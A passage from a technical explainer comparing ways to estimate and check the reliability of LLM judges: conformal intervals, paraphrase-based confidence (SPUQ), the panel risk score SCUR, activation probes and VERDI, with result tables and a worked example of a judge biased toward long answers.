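A paraphraser can preserve meaning and still violate this condition. Real paraphrasers tend to reuse words from their input, so the second version would probably lead to more paraphrases with "send back". Xin and colleagues therefore prove a bound for paraphrasers that are only approximately closed. With $m$ paraphrases, coverage changes by at most $m\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). For six paraphrases, the bound is 6 percentage points when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it is 30,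 which is too loose to be reassuring.

The proof also assumes that the same paraphraser rewords the test questions and generates the paraphrases used to compute the score. But in the experiments, a model reworded the test questions using seven different prompts at a temperature of 0.7, while the paraphrases for the score came from a single prompt at a temperature of 1.1. The weighted score needs a further assumption because the paper defines its weights in terms of the original question.

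In practice, coverage stayed high. With Qwen3-8B on five general datasets and one threshold per dataset, it ranged from 92% to 96% in the semi-reworded setting, and the sets contained 1.0 to 2.3 options on average. Averaging the model's raw probabilities over paraphrases, as SPUQ does, gave coverage of only 85% to 88%, so using paraphrases does not by itself keep a threshold reliable under new wording.

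#### The proxy's share of the improvement

A further experiment separated the effect of the proxy from the effect of the paraphrases. The table gives averages over the five datasets and three random seeds in the semi-reworded setting. The last column counts how many options enter or leave the prediction set when the question is reworded.

| Source of the probabilities | Paraphrases in the score | Coverage | Options in the set | Options that change |
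|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model probabilities | None | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Raw model probabilities | Six | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Proxy trained on raw probabilities | None | 89.7% | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| Proxy trained on activations | None | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Same, with paraphrases added to its training | None | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Same, with paraphrases added to its training | Six | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

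The complete method reduces the average set from 2.89 options to 1.33, and the proxy trained on activations achieves about 97% of that reduction without any paraphrases. The paraphrases mainly improve stability, as 16% fewer options change when the score uses six of them. With raw probabilities, however, they make the sets less stable.

#### Applying the scores to a 1–5 judge

A judge's five ratings can replace the answer options without changing the conformal step. The benefit may differ in size, because human ratings vary, unlike the single correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and no proxy can fully predict that variation. The score also ignores the order of the ratings, so a prediction set might contain 2 and 4 but not 3.

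The proxy needs many labels. Xin and colleagues used 4,000 questions from each dataset to develop it and another 3,000 for calibration, far more than the 200 to 500 labels that are enough to set a threshold. Reading activations also requires an open model. If a provider exposes only token probabilities, the user could train a proxy on those, which gave 44% of the reduction in set size. R2CCP does something similar with a judge's logits and also takes the order of the ratings into account.

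If the provider doesn't expose probabilities, vote shares are a poor substitute. None of the judge's six ratings of Answer A matched the human label of 2, so that label has a vote share of 0 and the highest possible nonconformity score, 1. If more than about 10% of the calibration labels receive no votes, the threshold for 90% coverage is also 1, and every set contains all five ratings. The residual divided by the spread is a better choice because it accounts for how far each label is from the judge's ratings.

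Rewording is easier to handle for a judge than for a question-answering system, because the user controls the judge's instructions and can run the same fixed paraphrases on the calibration items and the new ones. The guarantee then doesn't need distributional closedness. That condition matters when the wording of the graded text changes, for example when a company updates its chatbot to give the same information in a friendlier tone. Collecting new labels is then safer than relying on the condition.

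## Comparing the methods on the same judgments

Suppose a judge rates an answer 4, SPUQ gives that rating a confidence of 0.8, and a conformal method returns the interval from 3 to 5. If the human label is 3, the rating is wrong, but the interval contains the label. The item then counts as an error in the accuracy that ECE compares with confidence, and as a success in the conformal method's coverage.

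ECE can assess only confidence scores, and coverage only intervals. With a 90% target, every interval has the same stated confidence, so their ECE would be the gap between 90% and their overall coverage. If each rating, such as 4, were treated as a set with one label, coverage would equal the judge's accuracy, whatever the confidence scores.

A user can still rank items by either output. They can accept the most confident ratings first, or the ones with the narrowest intervals, and count the errors.

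### A fair protocol

1. Use the same labelled items, the same version of the judge and the same verdict on each item. Define an error in advance, for example a rating on the wrong side of the pass mark.
2. Give every method the same labels. With 400 labelled items, each method could use 200 for training, choosing settings or calibration, and keep the other 200 for testing.
3. Count the calls to the judge, and compare methods at an equal number of calls where possible.
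4. Rank the test items by each signal, breaking ties at random. Compare the error rates among the top 25%, 50% and 75%.
5. Report calibration separately, using ECE for confidence scores and coverage and width for intervals.

Comparing methods on the same verdicts matters because some methods change the verdict as well as the confidence. In the SCOPE experiments by Badshah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 75.7% of RewardBench pairs with one answer order and 80.7% with both orders combined. The AUROCs of the two approaches are therefore based on different sets of errors.

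One of their comparisons avoids this problem because its two methods query the judge in both orders and reach the same verdicts. One method averages the probabilities, and the other only checks whether the two choices agree. Averaging had the higher AUROC in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.016 to 0.105, so a user who has token probabilities is better off averaging them than reducing them to votes.

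The same experiments show why calibration needs a separate column from AUROC. Stated confidence was close to the judge's average accuracy, and it had a lower ECE than the averaged probabilities in 7 of the 12 combinations. But its AUROC was never above 0.502, so it was useless for choosing which verdicts to check.

In step 4, an interval method needs widths that vary for a good reason, which rules out the fixed residual because it gives every interval the same width. An acceptance rule such as the one in *Trust or Escalate* adds a threshold to the confidence scores. The threshold determines how far down the ranked list the user can accept judgments, but it leaves the order unchanged, so the rule isn't an alternative to the scores.

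Detecting small differences in step 4 requires many items. With 200 test items, the top half contains 100. If 20% of those are errors, the standard error of the error rate is 4 percentage points, so a 2-point gap between two methods could easily be due to chance.

No published study appears to have run SPUQ and conformal intervals on the same judge and dataset. SCOPE comes closest, since it compares several confidence scores on the same judges and then sets a conformal threshold. However, it swaps the order of the answers instead of paraphrasing the prompt. A direct comparison would be a small experiment, since rating the 1,600 SummEval summaries on one criterion with five paraphrases would take 8,000 extra calls.

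### A judge that overrates long answers

Stable errors affect the two families differently. Suppose the clothing shop's judge rates every long answer exactly two points too high, however the shop words the prompt. On short answers, it is either right or one point off. Here are the results for 1,000 answers, where "unanimous" means that all five paraphrases reproduce the original rating:

| Answers | Number | Wrong ratings | Error rate |
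|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unanimous | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Short, not unanimous | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Long, unanimous | 200 | 200 | 100% |

On the short answers alone, agreement among paraphrases is a useful signal of whether a rating is correct. Accepting only unanimous ratings gives an error rate of 5%, and the AUROC (treating each rating as either unanimous or not) is 0.78. With the long answers included, the error rate among unanimous ratings rises to 32% and the AUROC falls to 0.54. The long answers all have a confidence of 1, so they rank at the top when ratings are sorted by confidence.

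A conformal interval with a fixed residual does account for the long answers, but it is also wider for the short ones. On the short answers alone, the threshold for 90% coverage would be 1, and a rating of 4 would get the labels 3 to 5. When long answers make up 20% of the calibration set, the threshold rises to 2, and a rating of 4 gets the labels 2 to 5 whether the answer is long or short.

If only 5% of answers were long, the intervals wouldn't widen. A threshold of 1 would cover the other 95%, so coverage would be above target even though the intervals missed every long answer.

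An acceptance rule with a 10% error limit would also be safe but unhelpful. It would almost always accept no ratings, because 32% of the most confident ones are wrong.

#### Labels by group

The shop may already have enough labelled answers to detect the two-point bias. Among 200 of them, about 40 would be long, and comparing the judge's average error on long and short answers would reveal the bias. Even a half-point bias would probably show, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 0.18 if individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.

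The shop could then send long answers to a person or subtract two points from those answers' ratings. Subtracting two points would make 675 of the 700 unanimous ratings correct and bring the conformal threshold back to 1.

Comparing groups of answers helps only if the user chooses the right groups, and length does not always explain a judge's disagreement with human ratings. When Tiwari controlled for length, Llama-3-8B's correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.275 to 0.265, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.340 to 0.364. Grouping by subject was more informative, with Llama's correlation at 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, based on 60 answers in each group. Llama's near-perfect repeatability did not reveal this difference.

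A statistical model can search for groups that the user hasn't thought of. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of ten judges to predict whether its rating would be close to the human one, using inputs such as word count, readability and topic. For each item, they averaged the ratings of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. This average correlated better with human ratings than single judges or fixed panels did. In the shop's case, such a model could quickly learn that long answers are a problem if the calibration set contained enough of them.

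#### A second judge

A second judge without the length bias would give scores that differ by about two points on all 200 long answers, which would mark them for review. Adding another judge can reveal disagreement that repeating the prompt does not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 paper on judge reliability, judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1 but with one another only 76% of the time.

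But if the second judge also overrates long answers, its agreement makes the wrong ratings seem more reliable. The ratings of Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, much more strongly than either judge's ratings did with people's.

Adding more LLM judges may not reveal that human experts disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On the disputed answers, 22 models scored in or near the range of the two examiners in the majority, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Agreement was 0.77 among three of the strongest models and 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

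#### A must-change test

The shop can also test for length bias without human ratings. It takes 100 short answers and adds a paragraph of filler to each, including one promise the policy doesn't support. The longer answers are worse, so their ratings should fall. If the ratings rise, the judge favors longer answers.

Deleting a fact from long answers would be a weaker test. A judge that adds two points to every long answer can still lower the rating after the deletion, so it would pass despite the bias. The edit has to change the feature that causes the error, so the user must already suspect length.

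### SCUR

Ba and colleagues' risk score, SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), tries to find errors by a panel of judges without any human labels. Ba and colleagues first fit a model of how the judges behave:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives to Answer A on item $i$ under condition $c$, such as a swapped answer order or a stricter rubric. The term $q_i$ is the strength of the panel's shared preference, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to that preference, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards A. The term $\delta_c$ is the condition's effect on the whole panel, and $\kappa_{jc}$ adjusts that effect for judge $j$. The last term is random error.

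For each new item, the model predicts every judge's probability from the responses of the other judges. This produces three signals:

- Panel uncertainty, $U$, is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the panel is evenly split.
- Measurement cross-entropy, $C$, is high when a judge's own probability is far from the prediction, or when the judge is unsure.
- Perturbation sensitivity, $S$, is the average change in probability that the model expects when the conditions change.

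Each signal becomes a percentile $z$ among a separate set of unlabelled items. The score is then

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \bigl[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\bigr]^{1/3}$$

One very high percentile is enough to raise the score. On the pair of chatbot answers that the panel unanimously got wrong, $z^U$ was 0.652, $z^C$ was 0.482 and $z^S$ was above 0.999, which gives a score of 0.967.

To calculate an item's perturbation sensitivity, the model estimates the effect of each condition from all the items together, then calculates how much that effect would move a preference as strong as the item's. Two items with the same estimated preferences therefore get the same sensitivity, even if the verdict changed on only one of them. As a result, $U$ and $S$ overlap more than you would expect from their names.

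The table compares SCUR with whichever of four baselines did best on each measure. The baselines use the judges' votes or token probabilities under the original conditions. The last two columns give the error rate among the 50% of verdicts with the lowest risk.

| Benchmark | Judges | Conditions | Error rate, all verdicts | AUROC: baseline | SCUR | Error rate, safest half: baseline | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
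| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 2 | 34.3% | 0.674 | 0.696 | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 1 | 19.4% | 0.728 | 0.732 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 1 | 23.0% | 0.787 | 0.794 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 6 | 37.1% | 0.640 | 0.654 | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 6 | 21.0% | 0.603 | 0.632 | 17.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR came first every time, but its lead was small. On LLMEval², the safest half of each test set has only 20 items, so the difference of one percentage point equals a fifth of an item. The results for Chatbot Arena and MMLU are much more reliable because they use thousands of test items.

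Ba and colleagues don't report results with the perturbation term removed. HaluEval and MMLU have no perturbed conditions, so SCUR used only the other two signals there. Its AUROC gains were 0.004 and 0.007 on those datasets and 0.014 to 0.029 on the other three. Perturbation may explain the larger gains, but the tasks and panels also differ. On LLMBar and LLMEval², SCUR used six times as many judge responses as the baselines. A fairer test would average each baseline over the same six conditions.

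#### Errors on which the judges agree

Vote counts are least useful when most of the panel is wrong. On items where at least 80% of the judges chose the same answer, SCUR had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks. In a stricter test, Ba and colleagues compared only items with identical votes from every judge. SCUR's average AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.621 for the best baseline and 0.5 for vote counts, which can't separate such items.

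The judges' probabilities therefore give some indication of errors that their votes don't reveal, though it can be weak. When the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 0.8, SCUR's AUROC was 0.676 on Chatbot Arena but only 0.539 on LLMBar. If every judge on a panel confidently preferred longer answers under all conditions, all three signals would be low and SCUR would rank the resulting errors among the safest verdicts.

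Labels are also still needed to measure how many of the verdicts rated safest are wrong, because the score is not an error rate. A user who needs to keep the error rate below 10% could rank verdicts by SCUR and set the threshold with a labelled calibration set.

### Black-box methods on question answering

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output. Their benchmark, from June 2026, covers question answering and not judging, but it includes SPUQ and Inv-Entropy. The table gives averages for four models on three datasets with open-ended questions:

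| Method | Sampled answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| SPUQ | 5 | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Inv-Entropy | 5 | 0.756 | 0.120 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

SPUQ ranked sixth of the 11 sampling methods by AUROC, less than 0.01 behind the top method, SelfCheckGPT, which checks the model's answer against repeated answers to the same question. Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC in its creators' tests but the lowest of the 11 here, where it used only five versions of each question.

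The sampling methods all assessed the same answers, so their AUROCs are directly comparable. Their ECEs are less comparable because many of these methods don't produce a score from 0 to 1, and Wang and Zhang had to convert the scores using 50 labelled examples. A low ECE may partly reflect a good conversion.

The most useful result for judges is in the second row, where asking once for several candidate answers, with a probability for each, was almost as good as SPUQ with five samples. A judge could give a probability for each rating from 1 to 5 in a single response. SteerConf had the highest AUROC, 0.826. It rewords the prompt to make the model more cautious or more confident, then combines the stated confidence with the agreement among answers. Rewording seems to work better when combined with stated confidence than on its own.

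Whether this transfers to judges may depend on how recent the judge model is. In the SCOPE experiments, which used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, stated confidence was no better than chance at detecting errors. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that its prompt for stated confidence improved calibration on three judging benchmarks. The newest flagship models kept their accuracy with this prompt, but models from before 2025 became less accurate.

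### Training a model to recognise the judge's errors

With enough labels, a user can train a small model to predict whether a verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues use a linear probe, a regression on the judge's internal activations at the last token. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The probe needs one call to the judge and adds almost no computation.

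They trained probes on a collection with about 10,000 pairs of answers labelled for human preference and 13,000 labelled for correctness. These are the average ECEs for six judges:

| Test data | Stated confidence | Vote over ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same collection | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Preferences, same collection | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
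| RewardBench | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The probe was much better calibrated on three of the four datasets. It was worse on RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors and the probe's estimates were too cautious. If a user's items became easier or harder, they would need new labels for the probe, as they would for a conformal threshold.

The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence but only slightly better at ranking judgments. On JudgeBench, it had a higher AUROC for six of seven judges, but by less than 0.02 for five of them. For the sixth, Llama 8B, AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.52, which is still close to chance. If both methods accepted the same share of judgments, their error rates would probably be similar for most of these judges.

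The comparison also gives the probe thousands of labels but gives stated confidence none. Using the same labels to map each stated confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level might have removed much of the difference in ECE.

A probe can in principle detect a stable error, because it learns from human labels which verdicts are wrong. If the activations reflect answer length, the probe could learn to give long answers low confidence. Radharapu and colleagues didn't test this. Probes also need access to the judge's activations, which commercial providers don't usually offer.

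VERDI, by Qi and colleagues, doesn't need the activations. The judge breaks its evaluation into smaller checks, and VERDI measures whether the verdict follows from those checks, how clearly they favour it and how well the evidence supports them. A logistic regression combines these measures into a confidence score with no extra model calls. On three public datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini. It was only 0.56 to 0.70 for three Qwen3.5 models, but their token probabilities had done worse than chance. VERDI suits rubrics that a judge can check step by step, though a judge that consistently misreads the policy could still produce checks, evidence and a verdict that agree with each other.

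### Costs, guarantees and blind spots

| Method | Calls per item | Human labels | Access needed | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ, five paraphrases | 6 | About 30 to choose settings | Text output | None | Stable errors |
| Must-change edits, three per answer | 4 | None, but people check a sample of edits | Text output | None | Errors that the edits don't target |
| Fixed-residual interval | 1 | 200 to 500 | Text output | Average coverage | Which items are wrong |
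| CQR or R2CCP | 1 | 200 to 500, plus training items | Token probabilities | Average coverage | Errors with the same token probabilities as correct ratings |
| Acceptance rule from *Trust or Escalate* | As many as its confidence score needs | Usually hundreds | Whatever its score needs | Limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts | Which accepted verdicts are wrong |
| SCUR | 6 to 34 in the tests | None | Token probabilities from several judges | None | Errors that the whole panel shares |
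| Linear probe | 1 | Thousands in the tests | Internal activations | None | Items unlike its training data |

The guarantees hold only for new items that are exchangeable with the calibration set.

A conformal interval suits a report that gives individual scores because it shows how far the human rating might be from the judge's. For automatic acceptance, the user should choose the confidence score with the fewest errors in step 4 and set its threshold with the binomial test. For pairwise choices, the probability averaged over both answer orders is a good score to try first because it takes only two calls.

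Without labels, a team can use SPUQ or SCUR to choose which verdicts people check first, but neither can support a claim about the error rate. The team should also check some randomly chosen high-confidence items, because it could otherwise miss stable errors. Perturbations are also the best tool for fixing a judge's prompt, because a change in the ratings after one edit points to a specific cause. A probe makes sense for a company that runs an open judge on a large, steady stream of similar items.

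The clothing shop, with a closed judge and 200 labels, could first compare the judge's errors by topic and length and correct any large bias. It would then need fresh labels to set the interval. After that, it could paraphrase only for ratings close to the pass mark, where a small change would alter the decision. If those make up a fifth of the answers, the shop would make an average of two calls per answer instead of six.
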